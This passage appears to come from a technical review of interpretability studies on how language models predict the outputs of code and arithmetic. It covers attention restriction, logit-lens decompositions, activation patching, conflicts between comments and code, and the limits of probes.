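The model has to move two numbers to the last position before the late neurons can use them, and code seems to require a different route from symbolic arithmetic. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) sharply limited how tokens in Llama-3-8B exchange information. Up to layer 14, they replaced each token's vector with an average over many similar prompts containing the same token at that position, which removed information specific to the prompt's other tokens. In layers 15 and 16, the last token could attend to all the others. From layer 17 on, it could attend to almost nothing but itself.

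For sums such as `A + B + C`, the restricted model kept 99.5% of the answers that the full model got right. Only a handful of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 were essential, and three of them attended to the first, second and third number. The restricted model also solved sums phrased as "The sum of A and B is". The full model solved nearly all Python prompts of the form `a = 42; b = 20; print(a + b)`, but the restricted model kept only 0.1% of those correct answers for addition and 2.0% for subtraction.

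One likely reason is that in the Python prompt, the model must connect `a` and `b` to their values. As in the assignment chains, this can involve tokens other than the last one, and the restricted model blocks that exchange. But variable lookup cannot be the whole explanation, because the restricted model did just as badly on simple word problems without variables, at 0.5% and 2.0%.

The two Llama studies are consistent with each other. Code requires additional steps to find and deliver the numbers, but the late MLP neurons that then promote an answer are largely the same ones used for plain arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* would not detect the additional steps, because it kept attention and the early layers unchanged.

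### A loop and the same steps written out

A loop makes the calculation longer, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. In the following program, modelled on programs by Chen and colleagues, every step updates two variables that depend on each other.

```python
def step(n, p, q):
    for i in range(n):
        p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

result = step(3, 2, 6)
# The value of result is "
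```

The pair starts as (2, 6) and becomes (6, 3), (3, 7) and finally (7, 4), so the answer is `7`. The unrolled version performs the same updates without a loop:

```python
def step():
    p = 2
    q = 6
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

result = step()
# The value of result is "
```

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did worse on the unrolled version than on the loop, even though unrolling spares the model from working out how often to repeat the update: 28.0% of unrolled runs were resolved, compared with 35.5% of loop runs. The answer became available to a probe at similar depths in both forms, but it more often failed to become usable in the unrolled form, where 34.9% of runs were unresolved, compared with 23.8% for loops. The difference was largest for programs with two coupled variables.

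Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to loop syntax, but the two forms also differ in where the starting values appear. In their published example, as in the one above, the loop version has them in the function call, directly above the question. The unrolled version has them at the top of the function, with all the updates between them and the question. Some of the loop's advantage could therefore come from having the numbers closer to the readout position. A loop version with `p = 2` and `q = 6` inside the function would test this.

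### Where the loop pulls ahead

To find the components behind the difference, Chen and colleagues analysed 107 matched pairs with two coupled variables in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They compared the correct digit's logit at each layer between the two runs.

Up to layer 21, the two runs stay close. From layer 22, the loop run increasingly favours the correct digit, and its lead over the unrolled run reaches 2.76 logits at layer 26. Across layers 22 to 27, the MLP blocks add 1.34 to this lead, while attention reduces it by 0.97. At layer 26 alone, the MLP adds 1.35 and attention subtracts 0.05.

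The MLP at layer 26 stands out, since the MLP contributions of the other five layers must roughly cancel. But the MLP and attention totals add up to only 0.37 logits, far below the lead's peak of 2.76. Part of the lead may disappear in layer 27, and because of the model's rescaling step, contributions from separate layers need not add up exactly to the logits read at each layer. The decomposition is therefore better evidence of which components favour the loop than of how much of its lead they explain.

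### Transplanting the late MLP outputs

Chen and colleagues next copied MLP outputs from the loop run into the matching unrolled run, using 70 pairs in which the unrolled run had given a wrong answer. As a control, they copied outputs from an unrelated run instead. They calculated the share of the logit gap closed for the 69 pairs whose gap met their size criterion.

| What the researchers copied | Rise in the correct digit's logit | Share of the gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
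|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26, matching loop | 0.87 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, matching loop | 0.47 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output at layer 26, matching loop | 0.17 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, unrelated run | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

The first row looks contradictory, with most of the gap closed and most of the answers still wrong. The explanation is that the gap concerns only the correct digit. It compares that digit's logit in the loop run with its logit in the unrolled run, whereas the written answer depends on which digit has the highest logit within a single run. These invented numbers show how the two can come apart for the program above:

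| Run | Logit of `7` (correct) | Logit of `4` (wrong) | The model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 15.0 | 14.2 | 7 |
| Unrolled | 14.0 | 16.0 | 4 |
| Unrolled, after the transplant | 14.8 | 15.9 | 4 |

The transplant raises the logit of `7` by 0.8, closing 80% of the 1.0 gap between the runs. But `4` had a lead of 2.0 in the unrolled run, so it still wins by 1.1. In this example, the loop run is right mostly because it gives `4` a much lower logit, and the transplant barely changes that. Measuring the difference between the two digits' logits would have shown the problem. The choice of pairs may also matter. Chen and colleagues picked these 70 because the unrolled run was wrong. If the loop run was also wrong in some of them, closing the whole gap would probably not correct those answers.

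The logit changes are a useful check on the percentages. The two controls raise the correct digit's logit by similar amounts, 0.17 and 0.21, yet one closes 10.9% of the gap and the other 29.5%. This could happen if the researchers calculated a percentage for each pair and then averaged them, because pairs with small gaps would have a large influence on the average.

Both controls copy an output from layer 26 only, so the fair comparison is with the second row of the transplant table. In that row, the matching MLP output closes 59.8% of the gap, about twice as much as the unrelated one and over five times as much as attention. This supports the claim that the late MLP output contains something specific to the matching loop run. However, the unrelated output has about half the effect, so some of the benefit must be more general. For written answers, the single-layer comparison is one correction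 against none, which is no evidence of a difference. Copying both layers gives a more impressive 13 corrections, but there is no two-layer control to compare them with.

Even a perfect transplant would also carry over the results of earlier computation, as any patch at a late layer does. For example, the loop run may have prepared the two variables better at layer 15, in a form that does not yet affect the logits. The late MLP blocks would then convert that better input into support for the correct digit, and the runs would appear to separate only at layer 22.

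It is also unclear whether these blocks contain heuristic neurons like those in Llama, because Chen and colleagues worked with whole MLP outputs rather than individual neurons. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with such tokenizers may do arithmetic differently from the ones they studied.

### Different components in different models

The transplant results come from one model and one type of program. Chen and colleagues also compared how much attention and the MLP contribute when an overprocessed run switches to a wrong digit. This comparison gives reason to doubt that the same components would matter most in other models or types of program.

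In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, attention contributed more in 53 of 82 such runs and the MLP in 29. So within the same model, late MLP blocks help the loop form, while late attention is more often behind a switch to a wrong digit. Other model families gave different results:

| Model family | Share of late switches attributed to attention | Models that passed the reliability check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 67% | 4 of 4 |
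| Qwen2.5-Coder | 51% | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3 | 68% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama | 13% | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 25% | 1 of 1 |

The reliability check required the logit lens at the last layer to match the model's actual output in at least 90% of runs. Every model should pass, because after the last layer the logit lens is the same as the model's output step. Four of the sixteen models failed, which suggests a problem with the measurement in those models. In addition, the figures for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-Coder each come from a single model.

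Removing attention's support for the wrong digit helped little, even in runs where the analysis always pointed to attention. Of the 32 Qwen2.5-Coder-7B runs in which the wrong digit took the lead at layer 22 or 23, only one recovered.

### Failures by type of program

The shares of the four outcomes also depend on what the program asks the model to do. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out runs in which the probe was never correct:

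| Type of program | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along unchanged | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Conditionals | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Loops | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| Function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |

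The first two types have the highest share of resolved runs. In the first, the answer is already in the program. In Chen and colleagues' example of a conditional, the model only has to choose between `return 7` and `return 3`. The other types usually require the model to calculate a value, and at most about a third of their runs were resolved.

Making the calculation longer affected arithmetic and function calls differently. When programs went from two arithmetic steps to four, the resolved share fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and the overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. The probe found the answer at about the same depth as before, and the two readouts still often agreed on it at some layer, but the model then output a different answer.

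The function-call programs pass a value through nested functions that each change it slightly, for example by subtracting 1. Going from one level of nesting to three reduced the resolved share from 61.1% to 2.5% and raised the unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%. Here too, the probe usually found the answer at a similar depth, but in most runs there was no layer where the probe was correct and the model's remaining layers also produced the answer.

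Chen and colleagues conclude that longer arithmetic mainly causes the model to lose an answer that was ready, while deeper calls mainly prevent the answer from becoming ready. Their figures also allow a slightly different comparison:

| Program | Both readouts correct at some layer | Share of those runs with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two arithmetic steps | 68% | 63% |
| Four arithmetic steps | 60% | 21% |
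| One level of function calls | 79% | 77% |
| Three levels of function calls | 40% | 6% |

Deeper calls stop many answers from becoming ready, as Chen and colleagues report, but the model also loses a larger share of the ready answers than it does with four arithmetic steps. The two program types therefore differ in how often answers become ready, but this difference largely disappears in how often the model loses them afterward. Some of these apparent losses may only be chance agreements between the two readouts, which matter more when few runs succeed.

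All of these answers are single digits, so the findings do not show how a model loses or fails to complete a longer answer. With three levels of function calls, the reported shares imply that the model was right only about 5% of the time, half the rate of random guessing. Its errors are therefore unlikely to be random. It may, for instance, regularly skip one of the nested changes and return a value that is slightly off.

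## How names, comments and code compete to set an expected value

So far, the code has been the main source of the value. Most real functions also contain names and comments. These semantic cues suggest what the code does but do not affect what it does when run. If a cue is outdated or wrong, the model has two candidate values, one from the cue and one from the code. Abdelsalam and colleagues deliberately created such conflicts and used activation patching to trace them through four models.

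### Three versions of each function

The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each. In the aligned version, the cue and the code agree. The second version changes the cue and the third changes the code, each by one or two small edits. For the running example, the versions are:

| Version | Comment | Body | Result of `compute(4)` | Value the comment suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
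| Aligned | even | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `True` |
| Cue changed | odd | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `False` |
| Code changed | even | `n % 2 == 1` | `False` | `True` |

The two conflicting versions have opposite correct answers, which helps rule out shortcuts. A model that always answered `True` would get the second version right and the third wrong, and one that always followed the comment would get both wrong.

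The four models were CodeLlama-7B-Python and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model predicted the output of every version of the code and wrote unit tests for it. The researchers recorded whether each answer matched the result of running the code, the value suggested by the cue, both or neither.

### How often a wrong cue changes the answer

The table shows how many outputs each model predicted correctly.

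| Model | Aligned | Cue changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

On average, a conflict lowered correctness by 39.7 percentage points. Up to 49% of a model's answers to conflicting versions matched the misleading cue, and these answers often outnumbered the correct ones.

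The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary code, because the selection rule mentioned earlier required at least one model to answer the aligned version correctly and then follow the wrong cue. This rule would have produced an average drop of 25 points even if the other three models had been unaffected. The conflicts clearly affected more models than the rule required, but selection alone could account for more than half of the 39.7-point drop. The study's significance tests do not correct for this selection.

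*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of how common the problem is, because it did not select programs on which models failed. It inserted false comments at many points in all CRUXEval functions and in 479 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark based on programming contest solutions. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy on CRUXEval fell from 43.3% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.0% to 27.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across 17 models, the average loss was 12.0 points on CRUXEval and 16.0 on LiveCodeBench.

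The comments in the two studies differ too much to compare the sizes of the drops directly, but the two models tested in both rank the same way. A wrong cue caused a drop about twice as large for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama-3.1-8B on the 45 functions, and about three times as large on CRUXEval.

### Following "odd" through Qwen2.5-7B

For example, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched Qwen2.5-7B on the even/odd function described at the start, copying states from the "odd" run into the "even" run. The strongest effect moved from the changed word to the `0` in `n % 2 == 0`, and then, in the final layers, to the readout position.

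Of these three places, only the `0` could easily have shown no effect. In the running example, it is the last token of the function body and the first position that can draw on both the comment and the complete condition, so it is a plausible place for the model to combine them. However, the model might collect information at the end of a function regardless of which token is there. Storing the condition in a variable and returning that variable on the next line would show whether the effect stays at the `0` or moves to the new end.

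It is also unclear what the vector at the `0` contains. When the call comes after the function, as in the running example, this vector cannot yet contain the answer to `compute(4)`. It could contain the word "odd", an interpretation of the function ("true for odd numbers") or a general bias towards `False`. Pasting the same vector into a prompt that ends with `compute(5)` would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the vector contains the word or the interpretation, the patch should favour `True`, whereas a general bias would still favour `False`.

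### Carrier tokens across all the functions

The 45 functions, two kinds of conflict, four models and two patching directions give 720 runs, each covering many layers and positions. Across these runs, the researchers found 2,640 carrier tokens, which are intermediate tokens with a recovery score of at least 0.3. The median was one per run, but a minority of runs with many carriers raised the mean to 3.67.

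Some of those long lists may be unreliable. 720 is the number of all possible combinations, so the count seems to include pairs in which the edit barely changed the model's preference. In such pairs, tiny shifts can produce high recovery scores. The general pattern still held when the researchers changed the threshold for carriers.

The median peak layer was about 2 at the changed word or code, 10 to 11 at carrier tokens and 23 to 26 at the readout position. This order is extremely clear statistically, but the method produces much of it automatically. The changed word or code always scores 1 at the bottom of the model, and the readout position always scores 1 at the top. A carrier token always scores 0 at both ends, so its peak must fall in between.

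The useful findings are that few tokens act as carriers, that their median best score is as high as 0.52, and that they peak about a third of the way through the model, although a carrier could in principle have peaked at layer 20.

The peak layer also does not show when information first arrives. Suppose the readout position scores 0.20 at layer 16, 0.95 at layer 19 and 1.02 at layer 25. The score peaks at layer 25, but nearly all of the difference had arrived by layer 19. The first layer with a score above 0.5 would be a better measure of arrival. Similarly, if the score at the changed word peaks at layer 2 rather than layer 0, this probably reflects a slight overshoot above 1, not a separate processing step.

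The medians also combine two situations. If the edit is in the comment, every token of the function body can be a carrier. If the edit changes the `0` to a `1`, that token is the changed region, so any carriers must come after it.

The study patched whole residual stream vectors, so it does not identify the attention head that brings "odd" to the `0`, or any MLP block that combines it with the condition. Abdelsalam and colleagues present their sites as a short list to examine with path patching and similar methods.

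### Writing tests for contradictory code

In the second task, each model wrote three assertions for `compute` in the style of pytest, a popular Python testing tool. The researchers ran the assertions against the code. These are the pass rates, with the drop from the aligned version in brackets:

| Model | Cue changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.6% (−31.9) | 37.1% (−43.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% (−18.5) | 48.5% (−41.1) |
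| Mistral-7B | 50.7% (−27.0) | 34.1% (−43.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% (−20.5) | 52.7% (−30.3) |

The researchers selected the functions by the models' output predictions, not by their tests, so these drops are somewhat more independent evidence that the cues matter. The evidence is not fully independent, because a model that misreads a function in one task is likely to misread it in the other.

Between 18% and 42% of the assertions contained the value suggested by the misleading cue, and another 9% to 23% matched neither the cue nor the code.

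All four models did worse when the code had changed than when the cue had changed. This may be because many functions contain several cues, such as a comment and a descriptive variable name. When the code changes, it conflicts with all of them instead of just one.

### Tests that hide the conflict

In output prediction, the researchers choose the input. In test generation, the model chooses it, and some inputs cannot reveal the conflict. With the even/odd function, every whole number does. But consider this invented function:

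```python
# Check whether n is greater than 10
def compute(n):
    return n >= 10
```

The comment and the code disagree only about the number 10. `assert compute(15) == True` is correct under both readings, so it passes and the disagreement goes unnoticed. Up to 15% of the assertions written for conflicting versions were correct under both readings.

Assertions that are correct under both readings count as passes. If 50% of a model's assertions pass and 15% are correct under both readings, only 35% show that the model followed the code rather than the cue. This may partly explain why changing a cue generally lowered pass rates less than it lowered correctness in output prediction.

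A failing test at least draws a developer's attention to the function, but Abdelsalam and colleagues point out that a passing test with an uninformative input gives no such warning. For example, a model can give the right value for an input of 15 without distinguishing `>` from `>=`. Choosing the input is therefore part of writing a useful expected value.

### When a failing test is the useful one

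The pass rate measures whether assertions match the code's behavior, though either the code or the comment could be wrong. Suppose the comment describes a check for even numbers, but the developer typed `n % 2 == 1` by mistake. A model that follows the comment writes `assert compute(4) == True`. The test fails and exposes the bug, but the study counts the assertion as an error. If the comment was out of date instead, the same failure would be a false alarm, and the data don't show which case applies.

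This scoring convention is common. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), for example, classifies a generated assertion as correct if it runs successfully on the program under test. A model whose assertions always matched the code's actual behavior would score perfectly but find no bugs.

Tests that follow the code are less useful when the code is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, which reduced the fault detection rate from 25% to about 14%. The drops in pass rate therefore show that cues influence the expected value, but not that the tests became less useful. The separate labels for cue and code are more informative because they don't require deciding which of the two is right.

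### Cutting the test just before the value

To find where a cue influences an assertion, the researchers had to keep the assertion constant. Otherwise, a model might write `compute(4)` for one version of the function and `compute(7)` for the other, and the expected values would differ because of the input rather than the cue. Their procedure therefore starts from an assertion the model has already written.

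1. Cut the test immediately after `==`, so that it ends in `assert compute(4) ==`.
2. Determine the two competing values for this input, one from each version of the function. Here they are `True` and `False`. If they are the same, discard the assertion.
3. Add the same cut test to both versions of the function and patch between them as in output prediction.

The cut turns an open-ended writing task into a choice between two values at a known readout position. It also makes the test's own tokens available for patching. The results are close to those for output prediction, with the written test as an additional stage:

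| Site | Median peak layer, output prediction | Median peak layer, assertions | Median best recovery, assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cue or code | about 2 | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carriers in the prompt | 10–11 | 8–10 | 0.54 |
| Carriers in the written test | – | 11–13 | 0.54 |
| Readout position | 23–26 | last layer | 1.00 |

Carriers were again rare, averaging 2.35 tokens in the prompt and 1.64 in the written test, or about 5% of the eligible positions in each.

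The prompt carriers peaked about three layers earlier than those in the test, in a 28-layer model. The method forces both kinds of carrier to be 0 in the first and last rows of the table, but it does not force this difference between their peaks. The difference suggests that information about the conflict passes through the function's tokens before it reaches the test, although the peaks alone do not establish that one group of tokens passes information to the other.

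### When the model settles the expected value

The vectors at the function's tokens are complete before the model writes the first word of the test. They therefore cannot contain the expected value for an input of 4, because no 4 has appeared yet. At most, they can contain an interpretation of the function that gives the wrong value once the model chooses an input.

The model can work out the value only once it reaches the argument. Carriers in the written test may help compute it, for instance if they are at the `4` or the closing bracket. But the study's averages imply roughly 36 eligible positions in the written part, far more than the few tokens of `assert compute(4) ==`. Some carriers could therefore be in the opening lines of the test and only pass on the interpretation of the function.

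Patching a carrier token in the test at layers 11 to 13 can still recover about half of the difference. Later layers at the `==` must therefore still be using information from that token, directly or through other tokens, so the preference at this final position is usually not yet fixed. This suggests that the model settles on a value in the second half of its layers at the `==`, using an interpretation it began to form while processing the function.

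A wrong interpretation is likely to make all three assertions wrong in the same way, but if the model only miscalculates one value, the other two assertions may still be right. The published results do not show how often errors occurred together, which would be a simple way to check this two-step account.

Holding the test constant also excludes any effect a cue could have through the model's choice of input. The word "odd" in a comment might lead a model to test 7 instead of 4, which would change the expected value before the model reaches the `==`. Patching at the `==` cannot detect this because both runs contain the same input.

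The position of a test relative to the code could also matter. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026) compared Python tests placed inside a function's documentation with Rust tests in a separate block. The 12 models had to write a priority queue and, in the main comparison, keep the tests supplied in the prompt. Nearly all the models kept the Python tests, but three versions of Claude Opus left out all 28 Rust tests despite writing working code. In a Python-only follow-up, one of those versions kept all 26 tests from a separate block, so separation alone does not explain the omission.

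This study provides little evidence about how a model determines an expected value, because the prompt already contained the values and the models only had to reproduce them. Its internal measurements are of attention from markers such as `>>>`, which introduces a Python test, to the function's name and parameters.

### Taking the meaning out of names

Comments can state what a function does, but names usually give only a hint. Lam and colleagues replaced the names in programs with placeholders such as `Var_1`. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench, much less than they fell with false comments. Replacing names removed less information from CRUXEval because all its functions are already called `f`.

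Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, compared four ways of replacing names, using GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They tested 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench programs and 37 from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes. Averaging their results over the four models gives these accuracies for output prediction:

| Names | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
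|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4% | 85.1% |
| Neutral placeholders, such as `var1` | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| Strings of near-identical characters | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 87.2% | 81.1% |

Near-identical names lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, while misleading names lowered them by only three or four points. If these models relied on what names mean to predict the output, misleading names should have done the most damage. Near-identical names probably do more harm because they make variables hard to tell apart. In the assignment chains, the model found a value by matching the variable's name, and a similar lookup would be error-prone if every name looked almost the same. Part of the harm from renaming may therefore have nothing to do with meaning. The ClassEval figures are imprecise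 because a single program is worth 2.7 points.

Le and colleagues suggest that names can also cue a model to recall an answer from its training data. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs with different results and counted how often a model still gave the result for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with near-identical names and twice with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 showed the effect much less clearly. In these few cases, the value seems to have come from a remembered example that the names helped to retrieve, rather than from the code or from what the names suggest.

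### Why a cue matters more in some tasks

Misleading names caused a loss of three or four points, far less than the 39.7 points in the semantic-conflict study. Selection explains some of the difference, and the larger models are probably better at working out what code does. Written reasoning may also help. Le and colleagues published an example in which GPT-4o works through a program step by step before giving the result. Lam and colleagues measured the effect of such reasoning when comments were false. Across 17 models, the comments reduced accuracy by an average of 24% in relative terms when models answered directly, and by 15% when they reasoned step by step.

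Telling a model to ignore comments helped little when it had to answer directly. On LiveCodeBench programs with false comments, DeepSeek-V3 got 39.7% of the outputs right without this instruction and 41.8% with it. It got 67.8% right when there were no false comments. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still ten points below its result without false comments. The carrier tokens suggest one reason an instruction might fail. If it comes after the code, it cannot remove the information from the comment that the code's tokens already hold, and could only reduce how much later tokens use it.

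How easily the model can get the answer from the code also seems to matter. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two descriptions of a program. Neutral names made almost no difference for three of the four models. But when the names were taken from the program that the wrong description described, those three models' accuracy fell from about 99% to between 73% and 79%. The models were now more likely to choose the description that matched the borrowed names, so these names did more than remove useful information.

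The effect nearly disappeared when models had to identify the type of a variable from code that already determined it. Giving the variable a misleading name changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Shen and colleagues did not test output prediction, but results from Lam and colleagues fit the same explanation. False hints about a program's result lowered accuracy by an average of 7.1 points on CRUXEval and 17.8 points on the more complex LiveCodeBench programs.

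By this reasoning, a wrong comment should have little influence on the predicted output of a function as simple as `n % 2 == 0`. The comment may still be easier for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to use than the condition, especially when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. The 45 functions can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers kept only those on which a misleading cue had already overridden the code at least once.

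## Testing whether a located site does the work

In the even/odd function, copying the state at the `0` from one run into another can push the model towards `False`, but this does not establish that the model relies on the `0` in an ordinary run. Later layers may normally ignore the state at that site, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. The patch may also create an effect that never occurs without it. Each possibility needs a different test.

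### Intermediate values that the answer does not use

As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount, probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in neural networks. What such findings say about how a network works is harder to establish. The digit task of Darade and Thorat shows how convincing a mistaken account can look. For a number N, base B and digit position D, the correct answer is

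answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The formula suggests a calculation in stages. For N = 500, B = 8 and D = 1, a model could compute 8¹ = 8, divide 500 by 8 to get 62.5, round down to 62, and take the remainder after dividing by 8, which is 6.

Probes found these quantities in plausible places. At the token for D, they recovered B^D best at layer 0 (R² = 1.00, where 1 is perfect) and the quotient best at layer 2 (0.96). They recovered the answer best at layer 9, at the position that outputs the second answer digit (0.94). A linear formula using only N, B and D reached 0.50 for the quotient, so a simple correlation with the inputs does not explain the result. The evidence for the quotient is weaker when compared with untrained networks. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one for B^D, but never more than about a third of the gap for the quotient.

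If the output positions use the quotient, they should depend on the layers where it is easiest to read. Darade and Thorat tested this by blocking attention from the output positions to the D token in different ranges of layers.

| Blocked layers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

The models still got 91% right when the output positions could not read the D token from layer 2 onwards. Blocking layer 1 as well caused most of the drop in accuracy. Attention in layer 1 reads the vector that layer 0 produced, so the output positions mainly depend on information already present at the D token after layer 0. This makes the staged account less likely but doesn't refute it, because the quotient was already quite readable at that depth.

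Replacing the information is a more specific test than blocking it. In the example, a donor prompt with N = 700 has a quotient of 87.5 and an answer of 7. If the output positions take the quotient from the D token, giving them the donor's version should change the answer from 6 to 7. However, only donors with a different digit position had any effect, changing 99.84% of the answers to the donor's.

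This patch tests a route rather than a whole site, because Darade and Thorat replaced only what the output positions read from the D token's residual stream and left the stream itself unchanged. A search for a small set of sufficient attention connections gave a consistent result, with mostly separate routes from N, B and D to the output positions. The selected connections, about 20% of the candidates, preserved 93.40% accuracy.

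Darade and Thorat ruled out only that the D token supplies the quotient. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so those positions could still use a quotient.

### A readable sum that does not steer the answer

Those small models had learned a single task. In *Present but Hard to Read*, another version of *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) looked for an unwritten intermediate value in the pretrained model Ouro-1.4B. In one word problem, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. The answer is 30 + 30 − 13 = 47, and the intermediate sum, 60, never appears in the text. Merin examined Ouro's state at the 4 in 47, from which the model predicts the 7.

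At that position, a probe read the sum a + b better than copies of the inputs would allow. The signal also depended on the wording. When Merin changed the first step from receiving stickers to losing them, the probe read a − b better than a + b. But a state that only mixes the inputs with the answer could also produce such a signal. Merin built synthetic states of this kind, with no separate intermediate result, and they reproduced about half of the shift between a + b and a − b.

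To find out whether Ouro uses the sum, Merin replaced only part of the state:

new state = h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

Here h is the state for the original problem and h′ is the state for a partner problem. The matrix U contains nine directions associated with one quantity, such as the sum. UUᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the two states that lies along those directions.

Suppose the partner problem is 31 + 33 − 13 = 51. If Ouro reads the sum at this position and then subtracts 13, giving it the partner's sum should change the last digit from 7 to 1. Giving it the partner's answer should also produce a 1.

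This pair has a weakness. The sum always equals the answer plus the number subtracted, so directions associated with the sum may also carry part of the answer. Merin added pairs with equal answers, such as 30 + 30 − 13 = 47 and 31 + 33 − 17 = 47. The partner's sum, 64, should still change the last digit from 7 to 1, since 64 − 13 = 51, but the partner's answer cannot change it, because it also ends in 7.

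The table shows how often Ouro wrote the predicted digit when Merin patched the state after the third of its four passes.

| Replaced directions | Pairs with different answers | Pairs with equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 90.2% | – |
| a + b | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| a − b | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The 90% for the answer and the 0.3% for the sum come from different pairs, because replacing the answer changes nothing when both answers in a pair are equal. On the same pairs, the figures are 90.2% for the answer and 1.7% for the sum. The sum has almost no effect in either column.

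However, this patch may come too late. After the third pass, the answer is already strongly readable and could determine the next digit whatever happens to the sum. Similarly, if a program has already run `answer = total - 13`, changing `total` afterwards doesn't change `answer`. Merin therefore cautions that if the answer is left intact, patching the sum could show no effect even if Ouro had used the sum to compute that answer.

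Patching earlier was not enough by itself because later passes undid the change. After the first pass, even replacing the answer produced the partner's digit in only 0.9% of pairs, so a failed patch of the sum at that point would have been uninformative. Merin therefore held the chosen component at the partner's value after each of the first three passes. Holding the answer this way changed the written digit to the partner's in 91% of pairs, while holding the sum did so in at most 4%, about the same as the controls.

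In another test, Merin replaced the answer component with an average. Ouro then wrote its original digit in only about 31% of pairs, and the partner's sum still did not steer the result. But this intervention disrupted the output so much that it might have hidden an effect of the sum.

Holding the sum fixed gives the strongest evidence that the model does not use it, but Merin intervened only at the end of a pass. If the 24 layers of a pass recompute the sum and use it before the pass ends, the intervention would miss that use. The sum could also act at another token or along other directions. One version of the paper concludes that the sum is readable but not used at the tested position and in the tested directions. The other concludes more cautiously that the patches show no clear sign of use.

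### What a failed probe leaves open

Probes can also miss information that is present. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed in a single digit. A probe that could compare the ten copies identified the digit from the last prompt token about 90% of the time in both Ouro and Qwen2.5-1.5B. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, was right at most 23% of the time in Ouro and 14% in Qwen, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on 5,249 different questions raised these figures to only 36% and 19%.

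The digit changes the state slightly, while differences between questions change it much more along the same directions. Comparing copies of one question removes those larger differences. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence that information is absent. For example, probes recovered few of CodeLlama-13B's box contents, but the contents might be there in a form that an ordinary probe reads poorly. Merin tested this with copied digits, and computed values may behave differently.

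### Enough to change the answer, but not necessary for it

A located site may really influence the answer and still be dispensable, like either of the two heads in the earlier example that each send a sufficient signal. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average, can miss such a site. These invented figures show the pattern for `compute(4)`:

| Place where the experimenter removes the comment's information | Lead of `True` in logits |
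|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| The `0` in the function body | 2.8 |
| The closing bracket in the assertion | 2.9 |
| Both | −0.5 |

When one token serves as a backup for another, removing either one alone can leave the model's answer unchanged, even though removing both changes it. Testing candidate tokens together reveals such backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, not counting larger groups.

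Patching and ablation can also disagree because a patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, while an ablation removes everything the component contributes, including any effect on the answer's format. An ablation may therefore break the output for reasons unrelated to the value.

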